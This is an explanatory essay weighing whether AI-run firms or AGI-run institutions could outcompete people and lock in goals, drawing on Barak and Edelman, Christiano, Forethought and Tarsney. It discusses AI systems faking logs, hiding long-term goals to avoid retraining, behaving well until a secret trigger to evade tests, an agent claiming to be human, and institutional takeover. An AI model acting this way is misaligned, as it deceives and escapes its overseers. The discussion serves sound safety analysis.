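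Real businesses avoid some of these problems. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs put Luna, an agent based on a Claude model, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna received $100,000, a credit card and two human employees, and the shop has a three-year lease. An earlier agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office lost money at first and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

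If the shop stays open for all three years, Andon Labs will probably replace the model behind Luna several times, because developers now release new models every few months. Each new model would bring its own dispositions from training and inherit the notes and habits of the last. Several of the models Menon and colleagues tested adopted another agent's drift in that situation, and an agent meant to run for decades would change models dozens of times.

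## An AI-run firm against people with AI advisers

Luna's shop in San Francisco has competitors, and their owners can use AI too. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagined a similar contest between a firm whose AI chief executive sets its long-term strategy and a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. They argued that the AI-led firm would have little advantage, if any.

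They call an AI system short-term if people can judge each piece of its work on its own merits. Such a system may still act by itself, for example by driving a car or trading shares. A long-term system pursues goals such as raising a company's value over the next decade, and nobody can judge its strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

The essay responds to the fear that an AI with its own goals will take control of the world. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt the further assumption that in several important fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If that assumption is false, an AI that tried to take over would have to beat people equipped with the best short-term AI, who would be much stronger than people are today.

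### Why better forecasts stop helping

Barak and Edelman sketch a graph in which events become steadily less predictable the further ahead you look. The skill needed to make the best possible forecast rises at first and then falls, because beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as predicting the average weather for the time of year.

Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to be similar, because results depend on many people who are hard to predict. A chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only a huge tree of moves and replies can explain. The equivalent in business would be a strategy that nobody can justify briefly and works only if the company follows it to the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one on trust.

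One commenter proposed correcting the graph, because the skill needed for the best possible forecast may keep rising with how far ahead one looks, while the benefit of extra skill rises and then falls. The earlier model of noisy forecasts behaves this way. If a better forecaster halves the noise at every distance, the share of uncertainty that a forecast removes rises from 91% to 95% at one year, 50% to 67% at ten years, 9% to 17% at a hundred years, and 1% to 2% at a thousand. The better forecaster's lead is largest at middle distances, which is close to what Barak and Edelman need for their argument.

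### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman also compare human occupations, using figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked Swedish men's careers to the tests they took for military service at 18 or 19. The cognitive score runs from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
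|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

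That doesn't follow if leaders also need other qualities. Suppose companies choose the most suitable person in every thousand, and the correlation between suitability and test scores is 0.25. If both follow bell curves, the people chosen will average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. Yet in this example each extra point on the test raises suitability by the same amount on average, however high the score already is.

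Other Swedish findings suggest that ability keeps helping. In the table, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Dal Bó and colleagues found that ability also rises at each step from unelected candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) combined cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, and found that chief executives' pay rises almost linearly with these traits. But the correlations were fairly low, and chief executives differed from other skilled professionals most in non-cognitive ability. In a 2014 version of the study, Adams and colleagues attributed less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay to the three traits. The researchers also suggest, in a Science Norway article, that many of the most able people may not want the job.

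Edelman conceded in the online discussion that the comparison with chief executives might be the essay's weakest point. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show how a mind far outside it would perform. Barak accepted that nobody could rule out a large change beyond that range, but he saw no evidence for one.

### Long-term goals without unusual foresight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shared the essay's doubts that an AI would outwit humanity through elaborate long-term strategy. His main objection to the essay was that an AI with only ordinary skill at long-range planning could still acquire long-term goals and be dangerous.

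This could happen by accident as developers correct bad behaviour. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for good results in the first hour of use. The AI may learn to fake the logs. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains the AI to stop, the AI may learn never to tamper with logs, or never to tamper in a way that anyone will discover. In the second case, the AI has a goal that concerns what people find out much later, although the company only wanted good code.

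An AI might also acquire a long-term goal early in training. It would then have a reason to perform well on every short task, so that its developers wouldn't change the goal. Tests of its behaviour might not distinguish it from an AI that wanted only to do the task. In 2022, Christiano guessed that the problem with tampering had a 40% chance of becoming significant, and that this second problem had a 25% chance of becoming serious and resistant to simple fixes.

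Barak replied that companies would divide the work among many AIs, each with its own measurable objective. One might write code while another looked for bugs. Edelman thought companies would take tampering seriously because it would hurt their profits. Edelman added that hidden long-term goals would have to arise extremely consistently to show that only AIs with long-term goals can be powerful. Christiano answered that even an occasional hidden goal could be a problem if nobody could tell which AIs had one. A manager settling an argument between a coding AI and a testing AI might be like a layperson judging a dispute between two senior engineers.

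Edelman, who posts as benedelman, also asked a critic why an AI without superhuman foresight would be more likely to take over the world than people with long-term goals and short-term AI. One answer is that the people would depend on AI systems for defence. Christiano warned that if many of those systems had hidden goals, they might help the attacker. The human-led firm's advantage therefore depends on whether its AI advisers are really working for it.

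### Wealth and technology keep growing

Another critic argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. A chaotic system that stays within bounds typically settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, so the historical average eventually becomes the best forecast. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into one, and they are probably still far from their physical limits, so a planner could gain a lasting lead.

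Barak replied that you can split the future into a trend, which a simple rule captures well, and a chaotic part, which is just noise in the long run. Extra skill would then add little to a long-range forecast. This seems a good answer about forecasting. But a firm can gain from a trend that everyone can see if it acts on the trend more persistently than others do, and it can do this with a strategy as simple as reinvesting its profits.

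### What has changed since 2022

Some of the essay's assumptions about AI are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train models for mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve using tools.

Barak and Edelman also warned that training gets much harder as tasks get longer, because any step may lead to a dead end, so few attempts earn a reward. Developers have avoided much of this difficulty by starting with models that already make few mistakes and by choosing tasks whose results a computer can check. Training is still difficult for strategies whose results take a decade to appear, because there is no quick, reliable way to check them.

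In 2022 it was also unclear whether an AI could carry out a strategy lasting years. Agents have since succeeded at running simulated businesses, but this only partly settles the question.

The prediction that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive has held up better. Agents can build an operating system, but they still make much less profit running a simulated vending business than a strong human strategy would.

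If agents close that gap, the human chief executive may have little left to contribute. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once engines became so strong that the people were presumably no longer needed. A company could likewise keep a human chief executive who only approved what the AI advisers proposed.

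### When both firms can correct

Barak and Edelman's case rests mainly on the limits of prediction, as Heninger's argument about pinball did. But an agent can pursue a distant goal with short forecasts if it keeps renewing them. The AI chief executive can take small steps with measurable results and adjust as it goes, without needing a business version of the queen sacrifice. Barak and Edelman expect well-run companies to work this way anyway.

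The human-led firm can do this too, and it can respond to whatever the AI-led firm does. Suppose the AI-led firm wants trees on 10% of a region's farmland and the human-led firm wants none. Let x be the percentage of the farmland that has trees. Each year the AI-led firm closes 30% of the gap between x and 10, and the human-led firm closes 60% of the gap between x and 0. Another 10% of the trees die and are not replaced.

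next x = x + 0.3 · (10 − x) + 0.6 · (0 − x) − 0.1 · x

The terms in x cancel, so the result is 3 wherever x started. In general, x settles at an average of the set points, weighted by strength:

(0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 3

Without the rival, x would settle at 7.5. The rival therefore cuts the AI-led firm's effect by more than half and makes it hard to maintain. Every year the AI-led firm plants trees on 2.1% of the farmland, and the rival clears 1.8%. Better forecasts wouldn't help either firm, because nothing in the example is uncertain.

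If the AI systems that supply a third of the rival's strength changed sides, as Christiano feared, the strengths would be 0.5 and 0.4, and x would settle at 5.

Speed also matters. If the rival acts only every tenth year, x falls to 3 each time and then climbs back towards 7.5. x averages 6.4, even though the rival is twice as strong whenever it acts. People are slower than AI systems, but the human-led firm can let short-term AI make the quick responses. The firm is at a disadvantage only where a person has to approve each response.

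With these rules, both firms accept a result that neither wants. A firm that added up its past errors, as the body does by growing more beta cells, would keep increasing its effort until x reached its set point. If both firms did this, they would escalate until one could do no more, and a modest difference in resources could decide almost the whole outcome. Suppose the rival can clear at most 5% of the farmland a year. An AI-led firm that can plant at most 5% a year ends up with no lasting trees, but one that can plant 6% reaches its full goal of 10, because 5% makes up for the clearing and 1% replaces the trees that die.

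### Growing stronger over time

The balance between two controllers can shift even if neither becomes more skilful, because their resources can grow at different rates. Suppose both firms earn 5% a year on their assets, and the rival starts out twice as rich as the AI-led firm. The AI-led firm reinvests everything, while the rival's owners spend 2% of its assets each year, so the rival's assets grow by only 3%. If the two firms' strengths always add up to 0.9 and stay in proportion to their assets, the share of farmland with trees rises from 3% to 4.5% after 36 years, when the firms are equally rich. It reaches 7.0% after 100 years and 8.6% after 200.

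Reinvestment can make an effect larger, whereas a thermostat can at best keep it constant. Reinvestment can also make the effect more predictable. Suppose luck changes the ratio of the two firms' assets by about 10% in a typical year. The AI-led firm then has an even chance of being richer after 36 years, an 89% chance after 100 and a 99% chance after 200. Its advantage from faster growth builds up in proportion to time, while the effects of luck partly cancel and so build up only with the square root of time. This is the opposite of washing out, and supports the critic who pointed to growth.

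Barak and Edelman suggest another way in which wealth could lead to more wealth. If AI improves mainly through more computing power and data, they say, an AI's ability to improve itself may depend mostly on the resources it can acquire. A richer firm could then afford better AI. But this would help the human-led firm first, because it starts out richer.

This depends on the difference in growth lasting for a very long time. The rival's owners could spend less, and other firms could copy whatever made the AI-led firm successful. A government could tax the firm or break it up. Customers and lenders might prefer a firm run by people, as one participant in the discussion predicted. Another thought an AI could hire a person as its public face. And if the AI-led firm had a 2% chance each year of losing everything, it would have a 48% chance of surviving the 36 years it needs to catch up.

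A firm that cares only about the distant future might do better to invest for a century instead of planting trees, like the tree-planting system that could wait until 2900. People who watched only the number of trees would see no sign of its goal during that time, although its ability to pursue the goal would grow every year. If it grew until no rival could resist it, it would be in the position of a dominant institution.

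## Institutions run by general AI

A firm that outgrew every rival would still have to keep its own goal. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the most developed case that an institution could stay ahead of its rivals and keep its goal for millions of years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman posted the essay online in 2022, and Forethought released it the next year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run outcome, previously notably uncertain, narrows to a much smaller set of possibilities.

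Forethought argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution would satisfy two assumptions in the reply from repeated correction: that the controller stays in place and that its set point doesn't move.

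### Storing a goal and building systems that share it

Storing the goal accurately is the easiest step, since a few copies, regularly repaired, can preserve a record for a billion years. Storing enough information is harder, because a written text, whether the Bible or a rule such as "protect democracy", can't settle cases that its writers never imagined. Forethought proposes storing a mind that can answer questions, such as a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain or an AI system that has discussed many borderline cases with the institution's founders.

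The institution then needs AI systems that act on the stored goal. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Forethought thinks that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it than AI companies do, because the institution could manage with systems of roughly human ability. It could also ban competing systems, which would give it time for slow and expensive methods, such as studying every part of a system's internal workings. The system's values need not match the founders' perfectly either. A system that mostly shares them, and never has to hand over to a new generation, might stay closer to them than centuries of human heirs would.

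If people fail to solve alignment in time, Forethought expects misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so the argument doesn't imply that human governments would then carry on as usual.

Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones.

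### Keeping the goal from drifting

Error correction can't stop an AI system from changing its goal as it learns. If the system kept its goal in a separate file that learning didn't change, protecting the file would be enough. But people seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift, and the same may be true of AGI. Forethought therefore describes several ways an institution could keep its goal even if individual systems sometimes lost theirs.

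One way to correct drift is to restart the original system. When a new kind of dilemma comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy from storage, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to letting the US Supreme Court consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The restarted copy catches drift in other systems because it hasn't had the experiences that caused it. The copy also gives the institution a set point separate from the systems being corrected, which the three voting copies of a bit lacked.

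This matters most over a long series of successors. Suppose each version's values differ from the previous version's by 0.1%, always in the same direction, and a checker can detect only differences of 1% or more. The checker will never detect the change if it compares each version with its predecessor, but it will by the tenth successor if it compares each version with the original.

A restarted judge can't catch a flaw the original had, and its ruling depends on how somebody describes the case. So the institution would start several copies and give them the facts and arguments in different orders. If their rulings depended on the order, it would know the process was unreliable.

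Frequent resets limit drift that builds up slowly during routine work. Suppose each working copy has a 1% chance of drifting in a year. After a century without resets, 63% of the copies would have drifted. If the institution returned every copy to a tested state each month, only about 0.04% would be drifted at any moment. Resets don't help if copies encounter the same misleading argument in their work every month, since each fresh copy may fall for it again.

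Some jobs, such as scientific research, need a long memory, so the institution can't reset the systems that do them as often. Instead, it can have copies that know less supervise them. A supervisor would approve each new design without going through all the reasoning behind it, so whatever corrupted the researcher would be less likely to corrupt the supervisor. This catches catastrophic actions and conclusions that the original system would clearly reject, but it can miss harm that only someone with the researcher's knowledge would recognise.

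Majority votes catch random drift that affects only a few copies, just as they catch random flips in stored bits.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. Forethought argues that testers as capable as the system they are testing could spot anything that would give the test away. Today's developers often can't do this, as Fable 5.2's suspicions about its vending machine showed. A disloyal system could also wait for a signal the testers can't produce. For example, it might behave well until it saw the factors of a certain huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The institution would then need to supervise the system whenever such an input appeared, or find the hidden plan by inspecting the system's internals.

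If AI systems can suffer, some of these methods could be gravely wrong. Forethought discusses them anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use them.

### Removing the causes that ended past regimes

Past regimes rarely lasted more than a few centuries. Forethought reviews the reasons and argues that AGI could remove each of them.

| Cause of instability | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
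| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government or similar institution with no outside rivals |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems that don't age and have copies in many places |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Dominance too great for any invention to overturn, or an end to invention |
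| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems in every essential job, and surveillance |

Foreigners can destabilise a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime with no outsiders would face neither kind of pressure.

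The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Ending ageing therefore seems to prolong regimes only slightly while the other causes of their collapse remain. If four causes were equally likely to end a regime, even removing three of them would make regimes last only four times as long.

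Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects more broadly to treating immortality as a source of stability. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it, and it gradually stops working well. Hanson also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate, protected part. Forethought would have to reply that resets, supervision and restarted originals go well beyond anything a firm or nation has had.

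Natural disasters seem a smaller problem. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that they will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption does most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight for years and kills crops. An AI institution could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust cleared. Within one or two billion years, changes in the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, so an institution would have to settle elsewhere to last longer than that.

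That leaves human or AI opponents. In an extreme version of the plan, each person would have a separate AI system watching them at all times. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight computer chips that together could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion. Forethought reports that prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Forethought also expects that much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution might only need to stop others from building very destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control.

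Watching AI systems is harder than watching people, because a supervisor may not understand the plans of a more capable system. The institution might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own. Forethought is also unsure about computer security, since a single attack might do more damage when power is so centralised. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the institution when they first met, though they probably wouldn't meet for billions of years.

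The defence works only if the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Without it, a rival could keep reversing the institution's work, just as the tree-planting firm's rival kept clearing the land.

### When new information changes the goal

The devices against drift depend on somebody being able to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. Suppose founders store the goal of preserving a democracy in which each person has one vote, and AI systems with their own preferences later become common. If the institution doesn't count them as people, it may be excluding most of the population. If it does, whoever can afford the most computers can produce the most voters. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) raises this second problem for future democracies. The stored goal hasn't changed, but the word "person" no longer refers to one obvious group.

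A restarted original could rule on the case, but it would be making a new decision. Forethought suggests signs that a system has drifted. Its wishes may plainly contradict the stored values, or a less-informed copy given a fair summary of its reasoning may be sure that the system has broken a rule. Its conclusions may also depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. These checks work well for clear violations. But if the founders never considered what "person" means, the checks don't show which of two reasonable interpretations they would have chosen.

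An institution that feared drift enough could avoid difficult questions. It could stop its systems and everyone else from studying philosophy, and halt technological progress so that no cases arose that its founders hadn't considered. Forethought is most confident about this kind of stability. With enough stagnation, even an incoherent set of values could last, because nobody would discover the contradictions.

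Stagnation also has practical drawbacks. An institution that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave the Earth when it had to. It would also fall behind any rival that kept inventing, just as the firm whose owners spent part of its assets each year fell behind the one that reinvested everything. This is another reason the argument depends on uncontested dominance.

Institutions that did pursue philosophy might all end up with much the same values. In that case, as Forethought acknowledges, they could not preserve a wide variety of goals, and only institutions that refused to reflect could do so.

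### Copies that share a flaw

A majority vote works only if the copies make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 language models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it included weaker models. But when models answered a question wrongly, they also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

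Researchers can estimate how many independent votes a group is really worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6. Adding more helps very little, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case, even with a million voters.

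The accuracy of a vote is also limited. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its chance of error falls only to the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If one case in a hundred misleads most copies of a system, the vote will be wrong about 1% of the time, however many copies take part.

Copies of one system are especially likely to have this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design. Forethought suggests giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, which should help if their mistakes come from particular experiences. *Model Capability Dominates* found that telling copies of a model to solve competition mathematics problems in different ways didn't make their errors more varied,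 but such instructions are a much smaller change than years of separate experience.

The institution could also use AI systems with quite different designs. These systems would share fewer errors, but each might interpret the founders' goal slightly differently, so more of their disagreements would be about what the goal means.

Supervision has a similar weakness. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the checker shares the other system's assumptions and blind spots. It argues that alignment needs continual maintenance, and that a fixed amount of oversight can sustain it only up to a certain point. After that, it decays unless institutions get better at observing and steering their systems. If this is right, an institution can't rely forever on the checks its founders set up.

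### The objection from limited control

Some critics think no amount of oversight could keep such an institution to its goal. Every part of an AI system affects its surroundings in countless small ways, and a controller can detect and correct only a few of them. Some of these side effects will help the part survive or spread. Other programs might come to depend on it, for instance, so that nobody removes it. Over time such parts become more common, whether or not they serve the institution's goal. The critics argue that because this selection acts through every physical effect, including those the controller can't measure, it must eventually overcome the controller's corrections.

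They add that more monitoring makes the task bigger, because each monitor is also part of the system and can interact with every other part. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs, and far more combinations of three or more. Checking them also takes time, during which a small effect can grow into a large one.

One reply is that the critics assert this conclusion without proving it. Simple worlds in which a controller succeeds for ever are easy to imagine, so the impossibility would have to come from some particular fact about our world. A controller also doesn't need to track every effect, just as a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without tracking individual air molecules.

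Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. Diseases evolve because organisms make errors when they copy their genes, and Forethought argues that digital error correction could make such errors extremely rare. Resets would erase most of what a system had picked up since its last test. But learning produces differences even when copying is perfect, and systems can pass these on through notes or training data. Language models have already drifted after being given the record of another agent that had drifted. So selection could plausibly cause drift, and the institution would have to watch for it, but nobody has shown that it must defeat every possible controller.

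### Tomasik's reasons for and against

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik finds strong reasons on both sides of this question. An agent that cares about results has a reason to protect its goal. Tomasik borrows the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. By the agent's original standards, the change would be a disaster, so the agent should go to great lengths to prevent it. People make marriage vows and write company charters for similar reasons, but they can't copy their minds or restore an earlier version, as digital agents could.

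Goal preservation may also be an attractor state, which drifting goals eventually reach and then tend to stay in. Tomasik adds that goals might never reach this state, or might easily leave it again.

On the other hand, a civilisation's goals may result from the interaction of many agents rather than being kept in any one place, and may shift whenever the mix of agents changes. Software is also much easier to alter than a brain. Unless people work hard to preserve these goals, AGI might therefore make them drift faster than human values ever have.

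Self-improvement makes this harder. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI making a billion successive changes to itself is bound to go wrong unless it proves each change correct. To have even odds of making them all without a failure, it would need a failure rate below about seven in ten billion per change. An institution that can find and reverse bad changes later doesn't need to be that reliable, provided that none of them disables the checks. But Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove much about systems as opaque as today's, and a less intelligent system may be unable to judge a more intelligent successor. A restarted original would have the same problem. Forethought proposes making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and having many testers check it.

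Competition could make a society's values drift even if every agent's values stayed the same. Tomasik also quotes Hanson, who expects AI systems with well-protected values to change less internally than people do, and for systems with some values to gain influence over the rest. Tomasik adds that an AGI competing with others may have to improve itself quickly, at some risk to its goal.

Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals over the long run is hard, but considers the question open. Tomasik is more sceptical that today's human values will be the ones to last. Life has existed for billions of years, and it would be surprising if the values that became permanent happened to be those of people in the twenty-first century. Goals might drift a long way before anyone managed to make them permanent.

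### What is feasible and what is likely

Forethought considers the arguments about storing goals and resisting disruption solid, but is less certain of those about alignment and drift. It knows of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

None of this shows that anyone will build such an institution. Forethought accepts that almost nobody might want one whose goal they could never change, but it gives reasons why some people might. Past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, and many groups would like to permanently prevent certain disasters, such as the use of extremely destructive weapons. If AGI made wars and political upheavals come much faster, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to stay in power for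 life. They could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more later, so no single decision would have to commit anyone to a million years.

Another argument relies on the amount of time available. If there were a constant 0.1% chance each year of entering some permanent condition, the chance of having entered one would be 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. But the yearly chance might not stay constant. Extinction would also count as a permanent condition, so the argument gives little reason to expect an AGI institution in particular.

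Goldstein and Salib think the main uncertainty is political. No institution in history has had the dominance that the argument requires, and they see no obvious way for one to emerge from liberal democracies. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to keep any group from gaining that much power. Forethought points out that a world government has not been technically possible for long, which makes the lack of a precedent weaker evidence that such an institution is infeasible.

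Goldstein and Salib also question whether groups with different values would agree to it. Forethought suggests that such groups could build AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, laws and elections already allow commitments of many strengths and lengths, and that it isn't clear why anyone would prefer a permanent one. If AI systems had goals of their own, leaders would also have to bargain with them, much as they do with human supporters. This point challenges the assumption that somebody has solved alignment.

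In a democracy, voters can remove a government when things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy would be best. An AGI institution that checks every decision against its founders' goal has no similar way to discover that the goal was a mistake, so it might preserve the error. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all changes except those its founders endorsed, such as the results of voting or moral reflection. It would then protect the procedure by which people choose their values, while the values themselves could keep changing.

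## How long a defended state lasts and whose effect it is

How long an AGI institution could hold the world in a chosen state depends on its failure rate and whether that rate stays constant. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney gives a simple model that covers both single interventions and agents that keep correcting deviations.

If someone puts the world into a state it would not otherwise have been in, the difference lasts until an event after which the world would be in the same state whatever that person had done. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. If an AI system keeps a forest on some farmland, a nullifying event could be a war that destroys both the system and the trees, or the moment when people would have reforested the land anyway.

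If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r. A rate of 1% a year gives an average wait of 100 years, and a rate of one in a million gives a million years. Many effects end well before the average. At 1% a year, as with the thermostat that could break, half end within about 69 years, and only about one in 22,000 lasts 1,000 years.

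For a defended state, r is the chance that the controller fails plus the chance that it becomes redundant. Suppose the forest's keeper has a 0.1% chance per year of failing for good, and there is a 0.3% chance per year that people would have restored the forest without it. The keeper lasts 1,000 years on average, but the difference it makes lasts only 250. If the keeper never failed, that difference would still last only 333 years on average.

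The same reasoning applies to extinction, the usual example of a permanent effect. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. He also puts the chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe at around 50%, even if all life on Earth ended. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that such replacements appear less than once in a million years, so extinction would still make a difference for a very long time.

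Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on public health, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and if people never leave the solar system, reducing extinction risk does more good only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. With more optimistic guesses about what the money achieves and how much good life the solar system will support, it does more good even if r is 0.6% per year.

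Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it raises the expected duration. If there is a 99% chance that r is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year, the expected duration is about 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the improbable case. Tarsney is uneasy about relying on calculations like this, in which a tiny probability of an enormous result largely determines the answer.

### When the risk keeps falling

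An institution will eventually end if its risk of ending stays constant, however small, but it may last forever if that risk keeps falling. The table compares four institutions that each have a 10% chance of ending in their first century.

| Risk in later centuries | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
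| Halves each century down to 0.1%, then stays there | 81% | 74% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the century) | 74% | 59% | 19% | 0 |
| Halves each century without limit | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the risks for all centuries add up to no more than 20%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, states more generally that something has a chance of lasting for ever if its accumulated risk stays bounded.

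An institution won't necessarily last forever just because its risk of ending falls each century. If the risk is 10% divided by the number of the century, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the institution eventually ends, though it could easily outlast the Earth's forests. It also eventually ends if the risk stops falling at some minimum. At 0.1% a century, it can expect to last about another 100,000 years. To last forever, the safeguards an AGI institution might use against drift and disaster would have to keep improving fast enough, or reduce every remaining danger to zero.

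In MacAskill's example of how this might begin, the leaders of a new world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't need a way to rule for ever when they start, so the point of no return could come long before anyone has invented one.

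Whether they escape depends on what "very likely" means at each stage. If every period is twice as long as the last but has the same 10% risk of failure, they have a 35% chance of lasting about 10,000 years and a 6% chance of lasting 1.3 billion. That is far better than a 10% risk every decade, but their chance of lasting still shrinks towards zero. To escape for good, they would have to make each period safer as well as longer.

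The entrenchment can also deepen if a group at first secures only its own position and later starts to fix particular laws or values. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the idea to more hopeful cases. A country that led in AI might pause development for a month, use the month to think, and then decide to extend the pause. Delegates drafting a constitution for a world with AGI could adopt a temporary one and renegotiate it after a year. Nobody would have to agree at the start to a pause or a debate lasting decades.

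MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes using squared distances from the average, so the typical distance would shrink by only about 18%. The guess depends partly on AGI arriving soon enough. When MacAskill published the essay in August 2025, forecasts on Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's own summary, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three.

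These are one philosopher's estimates, and no statistical record supports them directly. A reader of the summary also wondered what would happen if several such institutions, or several immortal leaders, had conflicting values. They might compete indefinitely, and natural selection would determine the outcome.

### How to tell a falling rate from a constant one

Existing records show little sign that the risk keeps falling. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in the next year was about the same whatever its age, and half were gone within about a decade. At that rate, about one in 1,000 would last a century. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation caused 8%, so many companies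 presumably kept doing much the same work under other owners.

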